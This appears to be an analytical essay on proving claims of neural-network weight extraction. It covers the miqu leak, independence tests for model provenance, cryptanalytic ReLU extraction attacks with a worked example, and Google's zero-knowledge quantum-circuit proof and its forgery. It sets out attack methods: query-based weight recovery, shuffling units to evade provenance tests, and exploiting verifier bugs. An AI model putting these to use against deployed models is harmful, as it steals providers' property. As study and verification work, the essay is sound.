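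The paper reports no confirmation from OpenAI, and the company does not appear to have confirmed or denied the number since. Even if the widths OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues were public, they would not settle the matter, because they are for other versions of the model and OpenAI could have changed the size between versions. Readers also could not repeat the measurement cheaply, because OpenAI restricted its API after the team collected its data but before the paper appeared.

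The two teams also disagreed about whether a width should be secret. Carlini and colleagues withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. Finlayson and colleagues published their estimate and argued that knowing it would not help a competitor rebuild the last layer or improve its own model. They saw the weakness as a useful feature because customers could use it to detect when a provider replaces a model without telling them.

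### Committing to a number that others can guess

A claimant who agrees to keep a width secret may still want to prove later that they knew it. Publishing a plain hash of the width, say 4,608, would reveal it, because readers could hash every likely candidate and look for a match. All the widths of the LLaMA models are multiples of 128, and there are only 121 such multiples from 1,024 to 16,384.

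Hashing a longer sentence, such as "gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 has a width of 4608", is only a little better, since a reader can try likely wordings too. Adding a short salt, such as a random four-digit number, doesn't help much either, because a laptop can try all 121 × 10,000 combinations, about 1.2 million, in seconds. A salt of 128 random bits has about $3.4 \cdot 10^{38}$ possible values, so a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to rule out one width.

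Each secret also needs its own salt. If Carlini and colleagues had committed to all five widths with the same salt, opening the commitment for ada would have revealed the salt, and anyone could then have found the two withheld widths by trying the 121 candidates again.

Opening the commitment shows only that the claimant wrote down "4608" by a certain date. To check that number, readers still need the provider's figure or their own measurement. Even a match may be luck, because if an informed person would have considered ten widths plausible, a claimant who had measured nothing would have had about one chance in ten of guessing correctly.

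The commitment also needs precise wording. A claimant with the data of Finlayson and colleagues might commit to "between 4,600 and 4,650, probably 4,096" and then present an announced width of either 4,096 or 4,608 as a success. A fair commitment would name the model version, the query dates and a single number that counts as correct.

It would be much better to commit to the image than to the width, because nobody could guess the image. Finlayson and colleagues compared a single output from one version of a small Pythia model, saved during training, with the images of many saved versions. The output fitted the image of the version that had produced it, but not those of the versions saved just before and after, or of similar models. A reader who had kept some of the secret model's outputs could therefore check an opened image without the provider's help. But opening the image means publishing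 the extracted layer, which a responsible claimant wants to avoid.

### The miqu leak

Around 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, an anonymous user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A link appeared the same day on the message board 4chan. The model's listed prompt format, which is the pattern of markers around a user's text, was the same as Mistral's. Mistral had released some models openly but kept its strongest, Mistral Medium, behind an API. Users noticed that "miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper computers.

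Users could now run the model, but they disagreed about what it was. AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a digest of online discussions dated 30 January, reported that miqu could be a leak or a distillation of Mistral Medium and that nobody had proved either. Other users in the same digest thought that somebody had fine-tuned (further trained) Llama 2, Meta's openly released model.

They tested miqu mostly with benchmarks. In a post of 30 January, included in TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak unveils Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024), a user called N8 Programs reported that a 4-bit version scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. The user said this was higher than Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. The next day another user, quoted in Second State's *miqu-1-70b*, placed it just behind Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and reported about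 61% on HumanEval, a test of programming. TechBriefly also describes an undated test in which miqu correctly answered 17 of 18 multiple-choice questions from German data protection exams, no better than Mixtral 8x7B, which Mistral had already released.

These results made it hard to dismiss miqu as an amateur's experiment, but they were not enough to identify it. A score with one decimal place has about a thousand possible values, and very different models can share one. Miqu also did better than Mistral Medium on one benchmark and slightly worse on another. Quantisation or a different test set-up could cause such gaps between two copies of the same model, but so could a good distillation. The name and the prompt format were weaker evidence, because anyone can choose a name and fine-tune a model on Mistral's format.

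On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that an employee of an early-access customer had "leaked a quantised (and watermarked) version of an old model we trained". He added that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers, and that this training had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that Mensch did not ask Hugging Face's users to take the files down. He commented that the poster "might consider attribution".

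The acknowledgement revealed who had trained the model and how it got out, which no benchmark could have shown. It also contradicted a rumour that Mistral itself had leaked the model for publicity. But it did not confirm the most popular theory, that the model was Mistral Medium. Mensch wrote of "an old model" and did not mention Mistral Medium, yet Second State quoted the post and then told its readers how to run "the legendary Mistral Medium".

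Readers had to take Mensch's word for this, and he had more to gain from a false claim than OpenAI, which had admitted a weakness. He was claiming a model that no one else had claimed and that users were comparing with GPT-4, and in the same post he told them to "stay tuned" for better ones. Still, a false claim would have been risky because the real developer could have exposed it, and it is hard to see why Mistral would have invented a leak by its own customer. Outsiders could also test one part of the statement, because Meta had published the weights of Llama 2.

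### Telling a copy from an independently trained model

A year later, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) made that test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They test whether two models began training from independent sets of random weights. By their definition, two models trained on the same data are independent if each had its own random start. A model and its distilled imitation are also independent, but a fine-tuned model is not independent of the original.

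The test depends on the order of a network's hidden units, the small components inside each layer. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the network's outputs. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and the usual training methods apply the same rule to every unit, so training is as likely to produce a shuffled copy of a model as the model itself. An independently trained second model should therefore resemble the first no more than it resembles a randomly shuffled copy of the first. Fine-tuning leaves each unit in its place, so a model fine-tuned from the first will match the original order far better than any shuffle.

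Suppose a model has three hidden units with one weight each, 5, −2 and 1, and a second model has 4.8, −1.9 and 1.3. The sum of the squared differences is 0.14 in this order and at least 19.3 in the other five orders of the first model's units. An independent model would match the original order best with probability 1/6. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent. A p-value of 1/6 is weak evidence, but it can be much smaller with more units. Ten units have over 3.6 million possible orders, and real layers have thousands of units.

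A real layer has too many possible orders to try them all, so Zhu and colleagues first compared the original order with 99 random shuffles, which can't give a p-value below 1/100. They then devised a faster method that matches each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and measures how closely the matching follows the original order. If the models are independent, the matching is a random shuffle, so standard formulas give the p-value directly. Because the units in each layer can be shuffled separately, they could also combine all the layers' results into one much smaller p-value.

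The shuffles give each pair of models its own baseline, because earlier researchers had found that the plain distance between two related models is sometimes larger than that between two unrelated ones.

Zhu and colleagues applied the tests to 21 open models with the same architecture as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs. The tests gave negligible p-values for all 69 related pairs. The team also measured how much the models' next-token predictions differed, which is closer to what miqu's users had done with benchmarks. The table compares four of the models with Llama 2 7B. A higher number in the third column means the predictions differ more.

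| Model | Derived from Llama 2? | Difference in predictions (log scale) | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | no | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | no | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Code Llama 7B | yes | −10.62 | below $10^{-307}$ |
| Llemma 7B | yes | −10.24 | below $10^{-307}$ |

Judged by their predictions, the two unrelated models look closer to Llama 2 than its own descendants do. The descendants are easy to identify from their weights, even though Llemma had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens since Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on.

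Miqu was among the larger models the team tested, and its p-value against Llama 2 70B was also below $10^{-307}$, compared with 0.571 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.539 for Palmyra-Fin. Mensch's statement that miqu came from Llama 2 is therefore correct beyond reasonable doubt. But the team did not compare miqu with any weights from Mistral. Anyone could have downloaded Llama 2 and trained it further, so the claim that Mistral did so still depends on Mensch's word.

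The permutation argument can also help show how somebody obtained a model. Apart from tiny rounding effects, a model's answers do not depend on the order of its hidden units, so a person who has seen only the answers cannot know the order. A model distilled or extracted through queries should therefore not produce a tiny p-value in this test. If a provider ran the test on a claimant's file and got $10^{-300}$, the claimant must have started from the provider's file or a related one. An ordinary p-value would prove much less, because a thief can shuffle the units before showing anyone the file.

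Zhu and colleagues designed another test to catch such a thief. In many language models, each hidden unit computes two numbers from its input and multiplies them. A thief who shuffles the units must move both parts of each unit together to keep the outputs unchanged. The test matches the units of the two models using the first numbers, matches them again using the second, and checks whether the two matchings agree, as they do for a shuffled copy but not for an independent model. The team could not prove that the results are exact p-values, but the results behaved like p-values on the 141 unrelated pairs and were negligible for every related pair. The team also trained two models on the same data from different random starts. Over four stages of training, the results ranged from 0.809 down to 0.027, far above the values for related models.

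This test is harder to evade, but it reveals less about how the weights were obtained. The team replaced one layer of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with a randomly initialised layer trained to imitate the old one's outputs. The test still found the connection, whichever of the 32 layers they replaced. It might therefore recognise a network extracted through queries without being able to distinguish it from a stolen one.

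Neither test measures closeness in the sense an extraction claim requires, since Llemma got a negligible p-value even after a great deal of further training. The tests also can't distinguish a parent model from a child, or either from a sibling. Both need the two sets of weights, so they can be run only on open models or by someone who holds both files. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on fingerprinting models to verify their origin, continues work on the problem. Mistral or one of its early customers could compare miqu with the old model today, but readers would have to trust that they had used the right file.

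The watermark that Mensch mentioned might have offered a way around this. Zhu and colleagues describe training a model to complete a secret random string, so that the developer can later recognise a copy by giving it the beginning of the string. Mensch did not say what kind of watermark miqu contained. If it was of this kind, and if Mistral had published a salted hash of the string before the leak, it could have revealed the string and salt and let everyone try the string on miqu. The hash's early date would have ruled out the possibility that somebody had found the string by experimenting with the leaked files, and Mistral would not have had to show anyone its own weights.

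## Small networks extracted by researchers who hold the original

Users could not identify miqu because nobody outside Mistral and its early customers had the original to compare it with. Cryptographers who study extraction avoid this problem by attacking networks they trained themselves. Their attack program may only query the network, and afterwards they compare the weights it recovers with the real ones. They call this cryptanalytic extraction because it resembles breaking a cipher. The attacker chooses inputs and studies the outputs to recover the weights, which correspond to the secret key. The approach dates from *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020).

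### Finding the bends

The attack works on networks of ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the network's input moves along a straight line, its output changes at a constant rate until a neuron switches between zero and a positive value. A graph of the output along that line therefore consists of straight pieces joined at bends, and each bend marks an input where some neuron's sum is exactly zero.

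Suppose a secret network has two inputs and two neurons:

$$f(x, y) = 2\max(0,\; x + 3y - 6) + \max(0,\; 4x - 2y).$$

An attacker who knows this layout but none of the numbers can recover them in five steps.

1. The attacker fixes $y$ at 1 and varies $x$. The slope is 4 just below $x = 3$ and 6 just above it, so there is a bend at (3, 1). A binary search finds it by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the half whose ends have different slopes.
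2. At this bend the slope in the $x$ direction rises by 2, and the slope in the $y$ direction rises by 6. The second neuron contributes the same slope on both sides, so it cancels out. The first neuron's weights must therefore be in the ratio 1 to 3.
3. The neuron's sum is zero at (3, 1), so if its weights are 1 and 3, its bias is −6. A bend caused by the second neuron gives that neuron's weights and bias in the same way.
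4. The sign is still unknown, because a neuron computing $-x - 3y + 6$ would produce the same bend. The attacker moves away from (3, 1) in a direction that does not change the second neuron's sum. At (4, 3) the output has risen from 10 to 24, but at (2, −1) it is still 10, so the first neuron is off on that side.
5. The attacker can now calculate both neurons' outputs for any input, and finds the last layer by solving ordinary linear equations.

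In a deeper network, the attacker recovers the first layer, treats its outputs as the inputs of a smaller network, and repeats the procedure. Bends from deeper neurons also appear in the first round, but the attacker can tell them apart because they give inconsistent weights, while two bends from the same first-layer neuron give matching ones. At any one input, about half of a layer's neurons output zero, so the attacker can't learn the weights that follow them from that input and has to combine several partial results. Errors also grow with depth. An error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could ruin the recovery of the third, so the team refined each layer before moving on.

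Finding the signs was the hardest step. Except in networks whose layers narrow sufficiently, the computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Other researchers removed this obstacle in 2024, according to *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026).

### Two files for one network

Symmetries prevent the attack from recovering the exact weight file. The network above, for example, can also be written as

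$$f(x, y) = \max(0,\; 4x - 2y) + 0.2\max(0,\; 10x + 30y - 60).$$

Here the two neurons have swapped places. One of them also has weights and a bias ten times larger, and the last layer makes up for this by multiplying its output by 0.2 instead of 2. Numbers in the same position in the two files differ by as much as 60, yet both networks give the same output for every query. The scaling factor has to be positive, since a negative one would change the side on which the neuron is off. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) describe both symmetries in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* and add that a network can contain dead neurons, which never affect the output.

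Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov measure the aligned distance after matching each recovered neuron with a similar one in the original and rescaling it. This alignment has much less freedom than the one used to compare OpenAI's last layers, which had about a million adjustable numbers for ada. Their largest network has 784 inputs, 128 neurons and one output. Aligning it adjusts only the order of the neurons and 128 scale factors, while about 100,000 weights have to match, so alignment would bring a random guess almost no closer to the original.

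But a good copy can fail this comparison. For some networks, the copy's outputs agreed with the original's to within $3 \cdot 10^{-14}$ on a billion inputs, yet the team's matching procedure could not align the weights. The team suspected that these networks had further symmetries. A large aligned distance therefore does not prove that an extraction failed, although a small one is strong evidence of a match.

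### When two networks count as the same

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three aims. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is how often it gives the original's answer, right or wrong. Functional equivalence means the two models agree on every possible input. Suppose the original labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and a copy labels 95 correctly. If they make their mistakes on different pictures, the copy is more accurate but agrees with the original on only 85. Someone who wants a useful model might prefer this copy, but it would be poor evidence of extraction.

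Because computers round numbers, extracted networks rarely match the original exactly. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov therefore call two networks $f$ and $g$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs $S$ if

$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

In words, the outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on all but a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. Later papers on other kinds of network use the same definition, so readers can compare their results. Examples include *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) and *Algebraic Attack on Convolutional Neural Networks with Max Pooling* (2026).

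If $\delta$ is zero, $\varepsilon$ is a worst-case bound, so the error is at most $\varepsilon$ on every input in $S$. Finding the exact worst case is very hard, even for someone who holds both sets of weights. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every pair. But an upper limit on the error can be calculated from the weights. Errors in a layer's output come from errors in its input, weights and biases, and adding the largest possible effect of each, layer by layer, gives the limit for the whole network.

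Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov's printed formula for this limit leaves out part of the sum. Read literally, it gives an error of zero for a one-layer copy that computes $1.1x$ instead of $x$. However, every worst-case figure they report is larger than the corresponding error from random testing, as it should be, so the mistake may be only in the write-up.

In a simpler, sampled test, the team ran the original and the copy on a billion random inputs and recorded the largest difference between their outputs. For the network with 128 neurons, this was about $1 \cdot 10^{-8}$, compared with a worst-case bound of $4 \cdot 10^{-8}$. People who cannot see the weights can run this test because it needs only the two networks' outputs, but it can miss rare failures.

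### How much a sampled test proves

Suppose the copy fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs. One random input passes with probability $1 - p$, and $N$ independent random inputs all pass with probability $(1-p)^N$. To find the largest failure rate that could plausibly produce a perfect score, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad N \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives $p \approx 3/N$. After 3,000 inputs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the copy fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns them not to conclude from zero cases that a drug is harmless.

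By this rule, a billion inputs support a failure rate below $3 \cdot 10^{-9}$ with 95% confidence. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov report $\delta = 10^{-9}$ from their billion inputs, but they can claim that rate with only about 63% confidence. They would have needed three billion inputs for 95%. This hardly matters for their networks, which also have worst-case bounds, but it would matter if sampling were the only evidence, as in Google's 2026 proof about a withheld quantum circuit.

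No practical number of random samples can rule out a very rare difference between a network and its copy. Jagielski and colleagues describe networks that give a non-zero output on only a tiny share of inputs. With ordinary 8-bit pixels, a network 30 neurons wide can output zero on all but one in $10^{24}$ images, so a supposed copy that always output zero would pass any random test of practical size.

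The rule also applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. Nearly every random arrangement of 784 pixels looks like static, so a billion of them would probably not include one recognisable handwritten digit. A copy could match the original on all of them and still misread digits. A distilled imitation is more likely to match the original on digits but not on static, because it may have learned only from digits. Testing on unusual inputs therefore better distinguishes extraction from distillation, while testing on ordinary ones shows whether the copy would be useful.

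Even the 2020 paper is unclear about its inputs. In the introduction, each input value lies between 0 and 1, but in the results section, the inputs come from a ball whose radius equals the number of input values. For the networks with 784 input values, the first set reaches at most 28 from the origin, while the ball reaches 784. This matters because a slight difference in slope causes a larger difference in output as the inputs grow. In a disputed case, someone other than the claimant should choose the distribution, and should draw the inputs only after the claimant has committed to a copy. Otherwise the claimant could pick inputs on which almost any network would pass.

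### Attacks that see only labels

The 2020 attack needs the network's numerical output, but many services that classify images return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". An attacker can still search for inputs where the label changes. These inputs form a surface called the decision boundary. The boundary is flat until a neuron switches on or off, where it usually bends. The attacker follows the boundary and uses its bends to recover the weights.

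Access to labels alone also leaves more symmetries. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues point out in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) that multiplying all the output scores by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves every label unchanged. Researchers therefore have to use a looser definition of equivalence. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) allows the outputs to differ by a constant factor, and later work often counts how many labels agree.

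That 2024 paper presented the first label-only attack, which needed twice as many queries for each extra neuron. A month later, *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by another team that included Carlini, described an attack whose required resources reportedly grow only polynomially, as a fixed power of the network's size.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, disputed this. The attack assumes that a reasonable number of queries will find bends for every neuron. In trained networks, they found neurons that were almost always on. Such a neuron affects the output, so the attacker cannot ignore it, but it produces almost no bends. The number of queries needed to find a point where one switched off grew exponentially with depth, and if a neuron never switches off, no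 number of queries will find a bend. They instead work out the neuron's effect on the next layer, whose bends are easier to find. The resulting copy matches the original as long as the neuron stays on.

Their objection is right if a copy must match the original on every input. It matters less if a tiny failure rate is acceptable, because inputs that switch these neurons off are extremely rare and their method does not need to find them.

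A year later, Ito, Miura and Todo carried out what they believe is the first complete label-only attack on deep networks trained on real data (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). The networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons and classified small pictures of digits or clothes. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 inputs, which were random noise rather than pictures. That figure needs a baseline, because if a network gave 90% of noise the same label, a copy that always gave that label would match it 90% of the time.

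### Larger networks and unknown architectures

Most attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture, which providers often keep secret. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. One of its methods guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and tries to extract the next layer each time. When the guess is too high, the next layer's weights for the surplus neurons come out as zero, and the number of zeros shows how far to reduce the guess. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does the same for convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. It recovers the architecture of every network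 tested, both from numerical outputs and from labels.

The table compares some of the larger extractions. A network written 784-128-1 has 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and one output. LeNet-5 is a small convolutional network from the 1990s.

| Work | What the attack recovered | What the attacker saw | Queries | Worst-case output error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | all of 784-128-1 | numbers | 3 million | $4 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
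| Shen and colleagues | all of 784-64-64-10, including its architecture | numbers | 8 or 14 million, depending on the method | $1 \cdot 10^{-8}$ or $2 \cdot 10^{-8}$ |
| Chen and colleagues | second layer of 64-64-64-64-64-10, except signs | labels | 1.8 billion | $9 \cdot 10^{-12}$ |
| Chen and colleagues | convolutional layers of LeNet-5 | labels | 2.1 billion | $4 \cdot 10^{-9}$ |

Attacks that use only a model's output labels can be just as precise, but they need far more queries. Chen and colleagues used about 800,000 queries for each weight or bias in the two convolutional layers of LeNet-5, which contain fewer than 2,600 in total.

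### When the original helps the attack

Researchers who hold the original network can use it to measure success, but they can also use it to skip difficult steps. Shen and colleagues say in a footnote that they gave one of their methods the correct signs for three smaller networks. Chen and colleagues found bends in a network with 3,072 inputs by reading its internal slopes, although the rest of the attack used only what it had found. According to Ito and colleagues, the 2024 label-only attack also used internal information to find signs in trained networks. A later version of that paper added a complete attack from the outside, but on a network whose weights had not been learned from data.

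Biswas and colleagues call their experiments "assisted" because several steps read the original's weights or internal values. Even with that access, their copies of two colour-photograph classifiers gave the same label as the originals only 56% and 58% of the time. Their copies of the two smallest artificial networks agreed with the originals 98.9% to 99.9% of the time, but they warn that such agreement does not show the weights match.

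These disclosures appear in the papers but not in summaries that give only the final error. If an attack reads the original's weights at any step, its success does not show that an outsider could carry it out. Readers should check that the researchers used those weights only to score the result.

### The distance to a language model

None of the complete extractions described above involved many more than 100,000 weights. Pythia-1.4B, a small language model by current standards, has about 14,000 times as many. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per weight. At that rate, extracting Pythia-1.4B would take over 40 billion queries, and there is no evidence that the rate would stay so low in a much deeper network.

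Extracting a language model this way faces obstacles besides size. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov assume that the attacker can submit any numbers as input, that the network calculates with 64-bit precision, and that its output consists of straight pieces that meet at bends. A language model's API accepts tokens, so a customer cannot change an input by a millionth to measure a slope. Language models also usually run at 16-bit precision or less, which would hide such small changes anyway. Their attention and normalisation steps produce curves, so the output has no clean bends. The 2024 attack on OpenAI's models avoided these problems by recovering only the last layer, which is linear. The researchers likewise tested it first on open models whose weights they could check.

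### What the evidence is worth to a claimant

Several of the teams have published their code, so anyone with an ordinary computer can check this kind of evidence by training a small network, running the attack and measuring the error. Because the researchers own the networks, readers don't have to trust a provider and no one's secrets leak. The results also show how the weights were obtained, which is the hardest part of most extraction claims to prove. If the attack program had only query access, the weights must have come from the network's answers.

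Such a demonstration shows only that a method works on a certain kind of network. Extracting a hundred of their own networks does not show that a claimant attacked a company's model, let alone succeeded. It does make the claim more believable, especially if the company's model is similar to the test networks and its API gives the same kind of answers, but readers would still need a comparison with that model.

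A claimant who wants to keep the method secret could instead accept a challenge from a skeptic, who would train a new network, keep its weights private, and let the claimant query it. The claimant would return the extracted weights, and the skeptic would align them with the original and publish the error. The claimant could not use the original weights in the extraction, and would not have to reveal how the attack works. For a dangerous attack, this would be safer than publishing the code, but it would convince only people who trusted that the skeptic was not helping the claimant.

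## Google's proof of a withheld quantum circuit, 2026

A public program can check a hidden file on a skeptic's behalf, provided the claimant can prove that the program ran on the file and accepted it. Google did this for secret quantum circuits at the end of March 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman et al., 2026) estimated that a quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with nearly 20 times fewer physical qubits than the best earlier estimate. The researchers withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them. Most of them worked at Google Quantum AI, and the others were from UC Berkeley, the Ethereum Foundation and Stanford. Earlier researchers had apparently tried such proofs only on security flaws that were already public, so Google's proof is the closest precedent for a claimant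 who holds stolen weights and doesn't want to release them.

### The secret

Bitcoin and Ethereum rely on an elliptic curve named secp256k1. Its points are pairs $(x, y)$ that satisfy $y^2 = x^3 + 7$ modulo a certain 256-bit prime. The rule for adding two different points is

$$\lambda = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}, \qquad x_3 = \lambda^2 - x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_3 = \lambda(x_1 - x_3) - y_1.$$

With 17 as the prime, the sum of the points (1, 5) and (5, 8) is (2, 7). Here $\lambda$ is 3/4, which equals 5 modulo 17 because 4 × 5 = 20 leaves a remainder of 3. Then $x_3$ is 25 − 1 − 5 = 19, which reduces to 2, and $y_3$ is 5 × (1 − 2) − 5 = −10, which reduces to 7.

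A private key is a number $k$, and the matching public key is the point reached by adding together $k$ copies of a fixed starting point. Computing the public key from $k$ is easy, but no ordinary computer can recover $k$ from the public key in any practical time. A large quantum computer could do so using Shor's algorithm, in which most of the computation is adding points. Google withheld a circuit that does this addition with fewer computing resources.

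Researchers measure the resources such a circuit needs in logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit of quantum memory made of hundreds of physical qubits. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and the number of these gates largely determines the running time.

Craig Gidney, one of the Google researchers, had found the improvement about a year earlier and planned to publish it as usual. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), he describes objections to publication and the eventual compromise, a zero-knowledge proof. The team worried that publishing the full design would help attackers, but also that people who overestimated the resources an attack would need would delay replacing their cryptography. Publishing figures without evidence was also risky, because false alarms can damage confidence in a cryptocurrency. Babbush and Neven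 write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that Google also consulted the US government.

### What a zero-knowledge virtual machine proves

Google produced its proof with SP1, a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). A zkVM lets someone prove that they know a secret input that makes a public program finish with a given output. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proof convinces a reader that the prover ran the program on two numbers that add up to 5, without revealing whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

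For Google, the secret input was the circuit. The public program did four things:

1. It computed the SHA-256 hash of the circuit and output it as a commitment.
2. It fed the circuit's bytes into another hash function, SHAKE256, and used the result to generate 9,024 test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on every input, checked each answer against the correct sum, and counted the gates and qubits.
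4. It checked that the counts were within the limits Google had announced, and output the limits.

If a check failed, the program stopped with an error and Google got no proof.

Ordinary computers can't simulate most large quantum circuits, so the third step works only because Google's circuits belong to a class the team named "kickmix". Kickmix circuits consist of reversible versions of ordinary logic gates and some measurements and corrections that an ordinary computer can follow one input at a time.

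SP1 imitates a simple processor. Each instruction determines the memory's new contents from its previous contents, so a correct run satisfies a very long list of equations. SP1 cuts the run into pieces of about four million instructions, proves each piece, and repeatedly combines the proofs until one remains. That proof is short but does not fully hide the input, so SP1 wraps it in a second proof, made with a system called Groth16, which does. The reader checks the final proof with a verification key, a short value derived from the compiled program.

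Groth16 relies on elliptic curves that a large quantum computer could break. Babbush and colleagues point out that someone with the kind of quantum computer they warn about could forge their proof.

The published statement reveals that the circuit performs the addition with reversible classical logic and that the attack groups its additions into "windows". Both techniques were standard in recent work, so the team thought neither detail would help an attacker much.

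### From one addition to a whole attack

Press reports of the result quoted two sets of figures. The smaller, 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, is for one point addition, which is all the proof covers. The larger, 1,200 qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, is for the whole attack.

A plain version of Shor's algorithm needs 512 additions for a 256-bit key. Grouping them 16 at a time leaves 32, each with an extra table lookup that costs $3 \cdot 2^{16}$ Toffoli gates, or about 197,000. A direct lookup replaces the first addition, and extra work on an ordinary computer replaces the last three. That leaves 28. For the circuit with fewer qubits, the total is

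$$28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 196{,}608) \approx 81 \text{ million}.$$

The grouping also takes 16 more qubits. Google then rounded its announced figures up.

| Google's circuit | Proved for one addition | Calculated for the attack | Announced for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer qubits | 1,175 qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli gates | 1,191 qubits, 81 million | 1,200 qubits, 90 million |
| Fewer gates | 1,425 qubits, 2.1 million Toffoli gates | 1,441 qubits, 64 million | 1,450 qubits, 70 million |

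The step from the second column to the third is an ordinary published argument that specialists can check by hand. The estimate of fewer than 500,000 physical qubits depends on assumptions about future hardware and is not cryptographically proven. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software set out these limits within days in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026). The firm called Google's paper a strong signal but not conclusive evidence, and still advised clients to design new systems to resist quantum attacks.

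### Why 9,024 tests support only a 1% error rate

Shor's algorithm still works if the circuit gets a small share of the additions wrong. By the $3/N$ rule, passing all 9,024 tests would normally support an error rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Babbush and colleagues claim only that the error rate is below 1%.

They are right to be cautious, because the test inputs come from the circuit itself. Suppose a circuit fails on 0.03% of inputs, so that it has about a 5% chance of passing. Its owner can add two gates that cancel each other out, which leaves the computation unchanged but gives a new hash and 9,024 new inputs. After about 20 such attempts, one version will probably pass. At an error rate of 0.1% the owner needs about 8,000 attempts, which is still affordable. At 1% the chance of passing is

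$$(1 - 0.01)^{9024} \approx 2^{-130},$$

and nobody can make $2^{130}$ attempts.

People have exploited this in ECDSA.Fail, which copied Google's test method for a public contest to build more efficient point-addition circuits. In their paper *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) examined 400 accepted changes and found that 19 did essentially nothing except draw new test inputs, while about half combined a redraw with a real change. They also adapted the leading July circuit for use in a full attack and measured an error rate of 0.19% on 100,000 random inputs, which was not detectably different from the original entry's. The original entry had passed all 9,024 of its tests, but a circuit with that error rate would pass that many random tests only about once in 30 million attempts.

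There is no sign that Google did the same, and its 1% claim would hold even if it had. But the 1% applies to each addition, and the errors from an attack's 28 additions could add up to about 28% in the worst case. Symbolic Software complained that the paper did not work out this total. An attacker could rerun a failed attempt, so the omission affects the resource estimate more than the conclusion.

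### A forged proof

On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a proof for a circuit that seemed better than either of Google's, and Google's own verification code accepted it. The circuit had 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations instead of 17 million, and no Toffoli gates. Keegan Ryan made the proof using mistakes he had found in the public program that simulated the circuits, not a discovery about quantum computing.

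One mistake was that the program did not check whether every instruction in the secret file was one of the 18 known types. Ryan found that, for certain invalid types, the simulator still performed a Toffoli gate but skipped the line that counted it. His circuit actually used about 6 million of these gates.

The other mistake allowed circuits that no quantum computer could run. Quantum gates have to be reversible, so a circuit can't erase a qubit it has used for scratch work. It has to undo the work, which is much of what makes small circuits hard to design. The program did not check that a gate's two inputs and its output were different qubits, so Ryan could reset a qubit to zero by using it for all three, and build ordinary, irreversible logic.

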